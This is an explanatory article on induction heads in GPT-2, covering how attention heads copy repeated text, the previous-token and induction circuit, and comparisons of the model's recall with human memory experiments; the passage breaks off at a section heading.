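# Induction heads in GPT-2: how they copy repeated text and how the copying can be weakened

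## What are GPT-2, attention and induction heads?

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of neural network in which units called attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. A few of these heads are induction heads. When the current token has occurred before, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and raises the probability that GPT-2 assigns to that token. Induction heads account for much of GPT-2's ability to predict a passage when it appears a second time.

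GPT-2 is small and old by 2026 standards, but its weights are public and have not changed since release, so measurements from 2022 and 2026 describe the same model.

### The model and what it predicts

Radford, Wu and colleagues described four versions of GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). They trained all four on WebText, a collection of about 8 million documents gathered by following well-rated links on Reddit.

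| Version | Layers | Width of the residual stream | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 12 | 768 | 124 million |
| Medium | 24 | 1,024 | 355 million |
| Large | 36 | 1,280 | 774 million |
| XL | 48 | 1,600 | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI first miscounted the parameters, so older papers call the small model "117M" and the medium one "345M". Most experiments on copying use GPT-2 small, and below, "GPT-2" without a size means GPT-2 small.

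Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, documentation for a widely used software library, lists 12 attention heads in each of the small model's 12 layers, for 144 in total. Each layer also contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions. The input can hold at most 1,024 tokens.

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Common words have their own token, and rarer words are split into several tokens. A space before a word is part of the word's token, so "Hello" at the start of a text and "Hello" in the middle of a sentence are different tokens. Researchers use "repeated span" to mean a repetition of tokens, which is slightly stricter than a repetition of letters.

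GPT-2 begins by looking up a vector of 768 numbers for each token and adding a second vector of the same length for the token's position. These position embeddings are learned: training set their values, one vector for each of the 1,024 positions. The sum is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector that every head and MLP reads from and adds to. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the stream at position i as an exact sum:

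x(i) = emb(t(i)) + pos(i) + Σ Δ(c, i)

Here emb is the token's vector, pos is the position's vector, and Δ(c, i) is what component c has added at that position so far. Because components only add, a contribution from an early layer stays available to a much later one unless something in between cancels it. This also lets researchers study a single head by removing its term from the sum, running the rest of the model and seeing what changes.

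After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at each position into 50,257 raw scores, called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. A further step turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1.

Training has a single goal. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

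The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01. A model that spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8 on every token.

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. It is the number of equally likely options that would leave a model equally uncertain. Spreading probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens gives a perplexity of 50,257, and certainty about the right answer gives 1. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Radford and colleagues measured a perplexity of 29.41 for the small model and 18.34 for the largest. Near-perfect copying of a repeated passage would bring the perplexity on the repeat close to 1.

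### How attention works

An attention head computes three vectors at every position, called the query, the key and the value. Layer normalisation first rescales the residual stream at that position, and the head then multiplies the result by three learned matrices, one for each vector. In GPT-2 each vector has 64 numbers (768 divided among 12 heads). The query at one position and the key at another determine how strongly the first position attends to the second. The value at the second position holds the information that the head carries to the first.

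To work out how much position i attends to position j, the head multiplies the query at i and the key at j number by number, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of 64:

score(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √64

The softmax function then converts the scores for position i into weights:

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σ exp(score(i, m)), summing over every position m up to and including i

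Later positions are masked, because otherwise the model could copy the next token instead of predicting it. The head averages the values using the attention weights. A fourth matrix then expands the result from 64 numbers back to 768, and the head adds it to the residual stream at position i. For all positions at once, the weighted averages are softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is 64.

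Softmax converts a head's attention scores into weights that sum to 1, so raising one token's score lowers the weights of the others. Suppose three earlier tokens have scores of 3, 1 and 0. Their weights are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. If the second score rises to 3, the first token's weight falls to 0.488, even though its score is still 3. Adding the same amount to all three scores doesn't change the weights. An experimenter can therefore reduce a head's attention to a distant token by raising the scores of nearer tokens, without changing the distant token's score.

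The full table of weights is the head's attention pattern. Each row belongs to one position and sums to 1. Some kinds of behaviour are easy to spot in this table. For example, a head that always attends a fixed distance back produces a diagonal stripe. The pattern shows where the information comes from, but the value and output matrices determine how that information affects the prediction, so a head could put all its weight on the word "dogs" and still make "dogs" less likely to come next.

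Attention patterns can also be misread because much of GPT-2's attention goes to the first token, whatever that token is. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) measured this on 300 inputs of 40 tokens each, drawn from film reviews, mathematics problems and computer code. Across eight of the twelve layers, tokens in the second half of the input placed 56% of their attention on position 1. The share fell below 2% when the experimenters gave the first token the position embedding of the second, but hardly changed when they blanked out the first token's own vector, so the cause is the position and not the word. Heavy attention to the first token is a kind of resting state, and a head that shows it at some position is probably not copying anything there.

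### What makes a head an induction head

An induction head follows a rule that researchers write as [A][B] ... [A] → [B]. If token A came right before token B earlier in the input, and A has now appeared again, the head raises the probability that B comes next. A and B can be any tokens. The rule works just as well on a pair that never occurred in training, because the head has no stored list of likely pairs.

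*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of induction heads. It studied toy transformers with one or two layers and no MLPs. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads did a good deal of copying, but crudely, repeating an earlier token wherever general statistics made it a plausible successor to the current one. They could not use what had followed the current token earlier in the text. In two-layer models, some second-layer heads found earlier occurrences of the current token and copied what came next, using information from a first-layer head that records which token came just before each position. Where there was no earlier occurrence, these second-layer heads attended to the first token and did nothing. One-layer models do not develop induction heads because the mechanism needs heads in two successive layers.

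The 2021 work described a cluster of behaviours without drawing a sharp line around it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, supplied a definition that anyone can apply to a trained model. Feed the model a sequence of random tokens, then the same sequence again. An induction head is one that passes two tests on this input:

- **Prefix matching.** The head attends to the token that would come next if the earlier sequence repeated itself. The name refers to the tokens just before that target, its prefix, which match the tokens the model has just read.
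- **Copying.** The head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The second test checks what attention patterns don't show. Using random tokens also matters, because in ordinary prose a head might pick the right word just because that word tends to fit, as the heads in the one-layer models did. If the experimenter draws the tokens evenly from GPT-2's vocabulary, no model can average a loss below 10.8 on the first copy. On the second copy, the loss can fall almost to zero, but only if the model uses information from the first.

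The word "induction" is an analogy with inductive reasoning. B followed A before, so B will probably follow A again. This is often a good guess in real text. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, Radford and colleagues found that only 19% of the answers had not already appeared in the passage.

Olsson and colleagues note that real heads never pass the tests perfectly and that their scores form a continuum, with a group of heads far above chance. Any count of induction heads therefore depends on the cut-off. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), for example, also tests heads on a repeated random sequence and counts every head that scores above 0.3. By that standard, ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters have 13 to 15 induction heads when 64 random tokens appear twice.

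Researchers at the company Anthropic wrote both founding papers and experimented on their own models, not on GPT-2. In the second paper, Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and argued that induction heads, beyond literal copying, might account for most of a language model's ability to make better predictions as its input grows longer. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small models without MLPs, but only medium and correlational for large ones. GPT-2 has MLPs and twelve layers, so the clear results from two-layer models do not automatically apply to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, describes the mechanism as more complex in larger models but with the same core principle.

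Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran both tests on GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They drew 100 random tokens, showed the sequence twice, and computed an induction score for each of the 144 heads. The score is the average attention from a token in the second copy to the token 99 positions back, which is the token an induction head would predict next. For the copying test, they measured how far each head's output pointed in the direction that raises that token's logit. Some heads scored well on both tests, so GPT-2 contains induction heads under the 2022 definition.

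### A passage to follow, and how to count layers

Random tokens make a clean test, but natural text is easier to follow. *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (Vaidya, Turek and Huth, 2023) uses passages from transcripts of spoken stories, shown several times in a row to people and to GPT-2. One passage is 65 words long and appears three times without a break. The speaker envies a new acquaintance who has "this really cool job washing dogs".

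"Washing" is word 55 of the passage and "dogs" is word 56. On the first reading, nothing earlier in the text indicates that "dogs" comes next. The passage is 65 words long, so the second "washing" is word 120 of the input, and the model must predict word 121. An induction head at position 120 attends to the first "dogs", at position 56, which is 64 positions back. This distance is one less than the length of the passage and is the same for every word in the second reading. A head that attended 65 positions back would attend to the first "washing", which matches the current word, instead of the word to copy. At the third "washing", at position 185, the head can attend to two copies of "dogs", one 64 positions back and one 129.

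"Washing" is a convenient example because it occurs only once in the passage. The word "she" occurs three times, followed by "has", "had" and "really", so a match on "she" alone does not determine which of the three to copy.

These distances hold because Vaidya and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it a little further) so that each whole word became one token. The original model would split some words into several tokens, which would shift the positions. Their model is therefore similar but not identical to the public GPT-2 small, so comparing their numbers with those of other groups takes some care.

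The papers also number layers differently. Vaidya and colleagues number the layers from 1 to 12, while Wang and colleagues, like many researchers who study individual heads, number them from 0 to 11. The notation L5H1 follows the second convention and means head 1 of layer 5, with both numbers starting from 0. Layer numbers in Vaidya and colleagues are one higher than in this notation, so the "layer 6" that features heavily in their results is layer 5, which contains L5H1. Ran-Milo and colleagues also count from 1, so the eight layers in their attention measurements, which they number 4 to 11, are layers 3 to 10 in this notation.

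## How well does GPT-2 recall repeated text, compared with people?

GPT-2 predicts the second copy of a passage almost perfectly, even when several hundred tokens separate it from the first. People who read the same text improve slowly and keep making mistakes. The evidence about GPT-2 is strong and covers several kinds of text, but the direct comparison with people comes mainly from one experiment with five passages.

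### Lists that appear twice

In *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022) tested GPT-2 small on short stories in which a list of nouns appears twice. Each story begins "Before the meeting, Mary wrote down the following list of words:" and gives up to ten nouns. Mary then takes a break, comes back and reads the list again. Some lists contained random nouns ("device, singer, picture"), and others nouns from one category, such as birds. The researchers started with 23 lists and rotated each one so that every noun appeared in every position, which made 230 lists.

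To measure recall, they used surprisal. This is the loss on a token with a base-2 logarithm in place of the natural one, so its unit is the bit, and a probability of 0.5 gives a surprisal of 1 bit. Where GPT-2 splits a noun into several tokens, their surprisals add up. Repeat surprisal compares the two lists, leaving out the first noun of each:

repeat surprisal = 100% × (mean surprisal on the second list) / (mean surprisal on the first list)

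A value of 100% means the first list did not help, and a value near 0% means the model was almost certain of each noun in the second list. The table gives medians for lists of ten random nouns with 26 tokens between them. The last column is for a model with the same 12-layer design that the researchers trained on Wikitext-103, a much smaller collection of text than GPT-2's training data.

| Second list | GPT-2 small | Same design, trained on Wikitext-103 |
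|---|---|---|
| Same nouns, same order | 2% | 88% |
| Same nouns, new order | 58% | 92% |
| New nouns | 96% | 99% |

For example, if a noun has a surprisal of 12 bits the first time it appears, its probability is 1 in 4,096. If its surprisal falls to 2% of that when the text repeats, or 0.24 bits, its probability rises to about 0.85.

The reordered lists show that GPT-2 recalls the order of the words as well as the words themselves. A model that recalled all ten nouns but not their order would have to guess among the nouns still to come, and its surprisal would average about 2 bits per noun. If new nouns had a surprisal of 12 bits, that would be a repeat surprisal of 17%. GPT-2's repeat surprisal on reordered lists is much higher because it predicts the nouns in their original order, which puts its probability on the wrong noun.

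People find long lists harder to remember than short ones, but GPT-2's repeat surprisal stayed about the same for lists of 3, 5, 7 and 10 nouns. It also hardly changed when the researchers lengthened the intervening text from 26 tokens to 99, 194 and 435. GPT-2 is therefore not relying on a shortcut such as expecting any noun from the last 20 tokens to come up again. Changing "Mary" to "John" or scrambling the opening sentence made no difference. Scrambling the longest intervening text raised surprisal on reordered lists of random nouns by only 8%.

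GPT-2 learns this skill in training. A transformer with random weights had a repeat surprisal of 100%. The skill also depends on attention. When Armeni and colleagues shuffled the rows of the query and key matrices in all 12 layers of GPT-2, repeat surprisal for ten related nouns rose from 3% to 90%, and the model no longer distinguished the original order from a new one. The shuffling disrupts every head at once, so we can't tell from this result which heads matter.

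### The contrast with recurrent networks

The same study tested an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a type of recurrent network. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and must compress everything it has read into a fixed-size state, whereas a transformer can attend directly to any earlier token.

With 26 tokens between the lists, a first list of random nouns did not lower the LSTM's surprisal on the second list. Surprisal fell by about 5% when the nouns belonged to one category, because the LSTM gave higher probability to nouns of the same kind. With only four tokens in between, surprisal fell by 5% for three random nouns and 12% for three related ones. Reordering the list made little difference. The researchers concluded that the LSTM keeps a rough gist of the list and not the individual words.

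The 12-layer transformer in the last column of the table is a fairer comparison for this LSTM than GPT-2, which trained on far more text. The LSTM and this transformer both trained on Wikitext-103, and they predict ordinary Wikipedia text about equally well (perplexities of 41.8 and 40.6). The transformer has a modest advantage in recall. Its surprisal falls by 12% when text repeats, while the LSTM's doesn't fall. GPT-2's surprisal falls much further, to 2% of its original level, compared with 88% for the other transformer. The two transformers have the same design, and the difference is most likely due to the amount of training text.

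*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on the difference between architectures. It compared Pythia, a family of public transformers, with Mamba, a newer kind of model that also has a fixed-size state. Both had trained on the same large collection of text. The researchers showed each model two copies of a passage plus the first word of a third, and counted how often it completed the third copy without a mistake. On long passages, the smallest Pythia model (410 million parameters) did far better than the largest Mamba model (2.8 billion). When the researchers shuffled the words so the passage no longer made sense, the largest Mamba model never copied 300 tokens correctly.

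Jelassi and colleagues also proved that a model with a fixed-size state can reliably copy only a limited amount of random text. A random token from a vocabulary of D tokens carries log₂ D bits of information, or about 15.6 bits for GPT-2's vocabulary, so a random passage of L tokens carries L × log₂ D bits. A model whose state holds fewer bits than that can't reliably reproduce the passage. The large Mamba models had states big enough to hold the passages in the experiment, though, so their failures came from what they had learned to store, not from this limit.

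### When recall appears in training

OpenAI released only the finished GPT-2, so researchers can't track how its recall developed during training. But Pythia's developers published copies of their models from many points in training. Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak (2024), in *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*, tested eight of these models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at 18 points in training, using the Mary story with lists of three nouns.

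Recall appeared suddenly and early in training, which ran for about 300 billion tokens. Surprisal on the second list began to fall after about 1 billion tokens and levelled off at about 4 billion in the larger models and about 20 billion in the two smallest. By the end of training, seeing the first list reduced surprisal on the second by nearly 100% in every model above 31 million parameters, and by about 80% in the two smallest. GPT-2 small is several times larger than those two, so its near-perfect recall is normal for its size.

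Olsson and colleagues had seen a sudden improvement at a similar stage of training in their own models, when induction heads formed. The similar timing suggests that induction heads are also responsible for the recall of noun lists, but the 2024 experiments measured only the models' predictions, not their internal workings.

Recall also improves as a repetition goes on. In the 70-million-parameter model, the first copy of the list reduced surprisal by 62% on the first repeated noun and by 95% on the third. One repeated word could be a coincidence, but each further match makes it more likely that the whole list is repeating. When recall first appeared in training, it was 7 to 17 percentage points better for concrete nouns such as "whisky" than for abstract ones such as "respite". In the larger models, this difference had almost disappeared by the end of training.

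### People and GPT-2 on the same passages

None of these experiments tested people, but Vaidya and colleagues tested them with five passages, including the one about the job washing dogs. The passages are 52 to 107 words long. One appeared twice, three appeared three times and one four times, always with no other text between the repetitions.

The 100 participants, all fluent in English, took part online. Words appeared one at a time for 400 milliseconds each, with a 1.5-second pause after each showing of the passage. About every 13 words, the display stopped and showed the last ten words, and participants had ten seconds to type the next one. One prompt was "and excited and i hear alice bowman's voice over the", and the answer was "intercom". After a wrong answer, participants saw the correct word before going on. They knew that text would repeat but not where, and they could earn a bonus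 for good performance. Half of each person's prompts came at the same place in every showing, and the rest came in only one showing.

The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it matched the next word exactly, apart from capitals and stray spaces. They gave the same text to their whole-word version of GPT-2 small and scored its top prediction for each word.

On the first showing, people and GPT-2 were about equally accurate and tended to succeed on the same words. Both often guessed common function words such as "the" and missed rarer ones. People improved a little with each later showing, while GPT-2 was almost perfect from the second showing on. For one passage, the correlation between human and model accuracy across words was 0.87 on the first showing, 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third.

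The difference in accuracy between people and GPT-2 is a more solid result than the falling correlation, which Vaidya and colleagues took as evidence that the two use very different kinds of memory. A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If GPT-2 gets nearly every word right, its scores barely vary, so the correlation would be low whatever kind of memory people had.

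The size of that difference depends on the conditions. People read at 400 milliseconds per word, or 150 words a minute, and could not look back beyond the ten words in the prompt. They had to work from memory, while GPT-2 has the whole text available for every prediction. Jelassi and colleagues point out that people memorise very little but can translate whole novels if allowed to look back at the text. With time to study a 65-word passage, many participants could presumably have learned it by heart.

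Exact scoring also puts people at a disadvantage. Someone who remembers that the voice came over some kind of loudspeaker and types "speaker" gets no credit. *Memory in humans and deep language models* (2022) used data from people who filled in missing words in a story, some of whom had come across the story before, and gave each answer partial credit according to how close its meaning was to the right word. Scoring this way would probably narrow the gap between people and GPT-2, but it could not close the gap while people still make mistakes.

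Some features of the design helped people. The pauses marked where each repetition began, and GPT-2 received no such signal. After each miss, the correction showed participants the word again, and half of their prompts later reappeared.

Five passages and one small model are a narrow basis for general claims about human memory. Later work used the same data to fit a recency bias to GPT-2, so these limits apply there too.

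### How far back GPT-2 can copy

Fatigue limits how much text people can be tested on, so Vaidya and colleagues could test GPT-2 on much more. They drew 100 random spans of story text at each of 15 lengths, from 10 to 570 words in steps of 40. They repeated each span 15 times, or until the text filled GPT-2's input, and calculated the average perplexity for each showing.

On the first showing, perplexity was lower for longer spans because later words have more context. Within a few showings, it settled at a nearly perfect level. For short spans repeated many times, average perplexity stayed low but varied more between spans. So the near-perfect recall was not specific to the five passages.

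The word to copy is 569 tokens back in the longest spans and was up to 435 tokens back in the noun lists. Together, these results show that GPT-2's recall hardly fades over roughly half of its input. People's recall of a list, by contrast, falls with time roughly as a power law, quickly at first and then more slowly.

GPT-2's 1,024-token input limit restricts what this test can show about longer distances. With one token per word, only the spans of 10 and 50 words fit 15 times. A span of 490 words fits twice, and with a span of 570 words, only the first 454 words of the second copy fit. The results for long spans come from one repetition, sometimes an incomplete one. Text that no longer fits in the input has no effect on GPT-2's predictions, so GPT-2 can't copy it and could never show gradual forgetting over thousands of words, as a model with a longer input might.

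### Later comparisons with people

Eye-tracking avoids several weaknesses of the typing task because people read at their own pace and don't have to produce words. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times* (Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues, 2024) used recordings of 360 people reading newspaper articles. Each person read ten articles, then reread two of them.

People generally spend longer on words with high surprisal. When they read a paragraph a second time, they were faster overall but still slowed down at words that were hard to predict from the paragraph alone. When the researchers gave the language model an earlier copy of the paragraph, its surprisal fell almost to zero on every word and no longer predicted how long people looked at each one. The main analysis used the smallest of the Pythia models tested, and GPT-2 small gave the same result. The readers saw three to six other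 paragraphs between the two readings, even when they read the same article twice in a row. Adding those paragraphs to the model's input did not change the result.

This is good evidence that rereading does not make text as predictable for people as it does for GPT-2. It covers far more text than the five passages did, but reading time is an indirect measure of memory. People may also skim a familiar paragraph for reasons unrelated to predicting its words.

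In their review *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) discussed the typing and eye-tracking results together and argued that language models have superhuman short-term memory. They described the existing evidence as observational and preliminary. They called for experiments in which people read texts containing short lists, and researchers vary the length of the list and the amount of text before it is repeated. Such experiments would be close to the Mary experiment, but with human readers.

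Newer models show a similar pattern on psychologists' standard memory tests. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten such tests to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated all the sequences it saw, up to 20 digits. Telling the models to imitate a person with limited memory made little difference on most tests. GPT-2 was not tested, and repeating digits on request is a different task from predicting text.

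*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models made some human-like memory errors when judging whether they had seen an item before, although their recall was nearly perfect. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 models, including all four sizes of GPT-2, on the N-back task, in which the model reads a stream of letters and decides whether each one matches the letter N places earlier.

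All 15 models got worse as N grew, as people do. With N set to 2, they typically wrongly reported a match for 79% of the letters that had appeared one place too near or too far back, compared with 4% of other non-matching letters. But the newer models in the 2026 comparison were close to perfect with N up to 3.

The N-back task depends on exactly how far back a letter appeared, while continuing repeated text depends only on what followed last time, however long ago that was. GPT-2 is better than people at continuing a sequence that has started again, but this skill does not carry over to every test of memory. The models' residual streams still contained the information needed for the N-back task. A simple classifier that Gong trained on them could tell true matches from near misses almost perfectly, even on most of the trials where the models answered wrongly.

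## How does an induction head find and copy the next token?

To find the next token, an induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records at each position which token came just before. The induction head attends to the position whose record matches the current token and copies the token there. Several experiments show that GPT-2 uses this two-head circuit, but tests in a smaller model suggest that real induction heads also use other information.

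### The circuit, step by step

In the passage about the dog-washing job, GPT-2 has to predict "dogs" after the second "washing", at position 120.

1. At the first "dogs", position 56, a previous-token head attends to "washing" at position 55. It adds a vector to the residual stream that means, roughly, "the previous token was *washing*".
2. At position 120, an induction head in a later layer computes its query from "washing". The query matches the key at position 56, because that key contains the record of "washing". The head therefore puts most of its attention on position 56.
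3. The value at position 56 contains "dogs". The head's output matrix turns this value into a vector that raises the logit of "dogs", and the head adds the vector to the stream at position 120.

The first step happens when the model first reads the passage, before any of it repeats. At every position, the previous-token head adds a record of the preceding token to the residual stream, so the stream at "washing" also holds a record of "job".

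After step 1, the stream at position 56 holds both the token "dogs" and the record of "washing". It can hold both because they lie in different directions of the 768-dimensional stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that each head works with only a small part of the stream, so heads can easily write to separate parts. The induction head's key matrix extracts the record, and its value matrix extracts the token.

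The circuit needs two layers because all the heads in a layer run in parallel and can't use one another's output. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that, at the start, "dogs" and the second "washing" share no information that a head could match. Two heads were enough in the same paper's experiment, where a transformer with two layers, one head in each and no MLPs learned to predict an item's label from earlier pairs of items and labels.

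When small transformers were trained on an artificial copying task, previous-token heads formed in the first layer at the same time as induction heads formed in the second (*Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, 2026). The loss fell sharply at that point, about 200 steps into training. This is what one would expect if neither type of head is much use for copying without the other.

### The matrices that control attention and copying

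An attention head has four matrices, but they always act in pairs. Multiplying the query and key matrices together gives the QK matrix, W(QK) = W(Q)W(K)ᵀ, which sets how strongly position i attends to position j:

score(i, j) = x(i)ᵀ W(QK) x(j) / √64

Here x(i) and x(j) are the residual stream at the two positions after layer normalisation, and the formula leaves out small constant terms. Multiplying the output and value matrices gives the OV matrix, W(OV) = W(O)W(V)ᵀ, which sets what the head writes:

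output(i) = Σ weight(i, j) W(OV) x(j), summing over every position j up to and including i

In GPT-2, both products are 768 × 768 matrices, but each passes its input through only 64 numbers, so it can respond to at most 64 independent directions in the stream.

Elhage and colleagues introduced this way of writing attention, which lets us read a head's behaviour as a table of tokens. Let E be the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and U the matrix that turns the stream into logits. The product U W(OV) E has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry is how much attending to the column's token raises the logit of the row's token. In a copying head, the diagonal entries tend to be large and positive, because attending to "dogs" raises the logit of "dogs".

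A similar table shows the matching step. It has to include the previous-token head, since the key depends on that head's output:

Eᵀ W(QK, induction) W(OV, previous-token) E

The left-hand side takes the current token, and the right-hand side takes the token before the one the head might attend to. If the diagonal is large, the head attends to tokens that followed an earlier copy of the current token. The circuit can handle new pairs because no entry in the table is specific to a pair such as "washing dogs".

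Matches vary in strength, because the score is a product of vectors and similar tokens have similar vectors. "Washing" might match an earlier "cleaning", but less strongly than an earlier "washing". Olsson and colleagues suggested that this approximate matching lets the same heads continue patterns that aren't exact repetitions.

### A small numerical example

Suppose a toy model with a three-word vocabulary is given "job washing dogs job washing" and must predict the sixth word. At each position, the stream has three numbers that mark the current word and three that mark the previous word. A previous-token head has already filled in the second set.

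In this example, the induction head's QK matrix gives a score of 5 to any earlier position whose previous word matches the current word, and 0 to every other position. The current word is "washing", so only "dogs" at position 3 scores 5. The softmax gives it a weight of e⁵ / (e⁵ + 4) = 148.4 / 152.4, or 0.974. The other four positions get 0.0066 each.

In this example, the OV matrix adds 6 to the logit of any word that gets the head's full attention, and proportionally less if the attention is partial.

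| Word | Total attention | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 0.974 | 5.84 | 0.994 |
| washing | 0.013 | 0.08 | 0.003 |
| job | 0.013 | 0.08 | 0.003 |

Without the previous-token head, no position would hold a record for the induction head to match, so all five scores would be 0. The induction head would still copy, but it would spread its attention evenly across the five positions and would not favor the right word. The words "job" and "washing" have each appeared twice and "dogs" once, so "job" and "washing" would each get 0.4 of the attention and "dogs" would get 0.2. The logits would be 2.4, 2.4 and 1.2, and the probability of "dogs" would fall to 0.13.

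The attention weight also depends on the length of the text. At position 120 of the real passage, the softmax covers 120 positions. If one of them scores 5 and the rest score 0, its weight is 148.4 / 267.4, or 0.55. A score of 10 brings the weight back up to 0.995. An induction head therefore needs a large difference in scores to copy reliably from a long text.

### Three ways for one head to affect another

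The toy model's QK matrix compares the current word with the previous-word record and ignores everything else. A real QK matrix compares everything in the stream at one position with everything at the other. To isolate the previous-token head's part, Wang splits the stream at each position into that head's output, p, and the rest, r. The score then expands into four terms:

8 × score(i, j) = r(i)ᵀ W(QK) r(j) + r(i)ᵀ W(QK) p(j) + p(i)ᵀ W(QK) r(j) + p(i)ᵀ W(QK) p(j)

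The factor of 8 is √64. For the second "washing" and the first "dogs", the terms make these comparisons:

| Term | From position 120 | From position 56 | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| r, r | "washing" | "dogs" | Does not use the previous-token head |
| r, p | "washing" | previous token was "washing" | K-composition |
| p, r | previous token was "job" | "dogs" | Q-composition |
| p, p | previous token was "job" | previous token was "washing" | Both at once |

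Only the second row contains a match. Researchers call this route K-composition because the earlier head's output enters the later head's keys; in Q-composition, it enters the queries. The last term uses both routes, and Wang proved that its strength, when suitably scaled, can't exceed that of either route alone.

An earlier head's output can also enter the later head's values, which is called V-composition. This changes what the later head copies but not where it attends. The basic circuit works without V-composition because "dogs" is already in the residual stream at position 56.

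Induction can also work through Q-composition, and Olsson and colleagues describe such a mechanism in GPT-2. For example, an earlier head could attend from the second "washing" to the first and copy the first one's position, 55, into the stream at position 120. The induction head could then use that position in its query to attend to position 56. This circuit would produce the same attention pattern without any record of previous tokens, so the pattern alone isn't enough to identify which circuit a model uses.

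### The wiring in GPT-2

In a 2022 study of GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues tested both routes by path patching, which replaces the signal one component sends to another with the signal from a different text and leaves the rest of the model's input unchanged. They used sentences like "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". At the second "John", the induction heads attend to the word after the first "John".

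The researchers patched the signals entering the induction heads' keys at that word and found that the heads that made a difference mostly attend to the previous token. Patching the signals entering the queries had no significant effect. This is direct evidence for K-composition in GPT-2, but it comes from short sentences in which one name repeats, so Q-composition could still contribute when a long passage repeats.

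The 2026 communication map, by a different Wang, looks for the same links in GPT-2's weights, without running any text. It measures how well the directions that one component writes line up with the directions that another reads, using a coupling coefficient:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

W is the writer's matrix and R is the reader's. For K-composition, W is the earlier head's OV matrix and R is the later head's QK matrix. The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If R maps every direction that W writes to zero, C is 0. If W writes to a single direction and R reads from a single direction, C is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them, so two directions 60 degrees apart have a C of 0.5. For two matrices at random orientations in GPT-2's stream, C² averages 1/768, which corresponds to a C of about 0.036.

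By this measure, L4H11 has the strongest K-composition of any earlier head with each of the five induction heads that Wang identified from their behaviour. Those five heads are in layers 5 to 7, so each has between 60 and 84 earlier heads that could have ranked first. The ranking is more informative than the size of the coefficient, because 55% of all pairs of heads have K-composition significantly above chance. The map shows that the weights would let one head affect another, but not whether this happens on any particular text.

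Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), however, found in *Talking Heads* that the same score was too noisy to be useful on whole matrices, since pairs of heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. They got clearer results by splitting a head's matrix into 64 components, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. One component of L8H6 stood out by five standard deviations in its Q-composition with L9H9, a head that copies names. Two components of L3H0 also stood out in their V-composition with L7H9.

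They found no such component in the link from L4H11 to L5H5, one of the induction heads. A likely reason is that this link carries more information than the others. One or two directions can encode whether a word is a duplicate, or which of two names came first. L4H11 probably has to use many directions at once to identify the previous token out of 50,257 possibilities, so the link could be strong overall without any one component standing out.

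Changing L4H11's attention gives causal evidence that its output reaches the copying circuit. In one experiment, GPT-2 had to continue a repeated phrase after "ninja" and gave "turtle" a probability of 99%. The experimenters then changed L4H11's attention so that "pirate" received the record of "ninja" that normally goes to "turtle", and doubled the head's output. GPT-2 then gave "pirate" 65% and "turtle" 26%. This error is what we would expect from the circuit, because the induction head copies whichever word has the matching record.

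Without the doubling, the change had little effect, which suggests that L4H11 isn't the only source of the record. Wang's ablation results also support this. Wang measured the induction gain, which is how much the loss drops between the first and second copy of a block of random tokens. The gain is 12.4 in the intact model, and replacing L4H11's output with its average reduced it by only 1.9%. Several other heads in GPT-2 also attend mainly to the previous token, and the induction heads can presumably use their output instead.

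A better test would remove all the previous-token heads at once. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) did this in three larger models, removing eight or nine heads from each, and accuracy on a synthetic induction task fell to zero or nearly zero. But the models were already poor at this task. Pythia 1B's accuracy fell from 4.05% to 0%, compared with 4.40% after removing random heads, and OLMo 1B's fell from 1% to 0%. In the third model, OLMoE, removing random heads caused most of the same drop. Only the Pythia result offers much support for the circuit, and none of the three models is GPT-2.

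### How L4H11 finds the previous token

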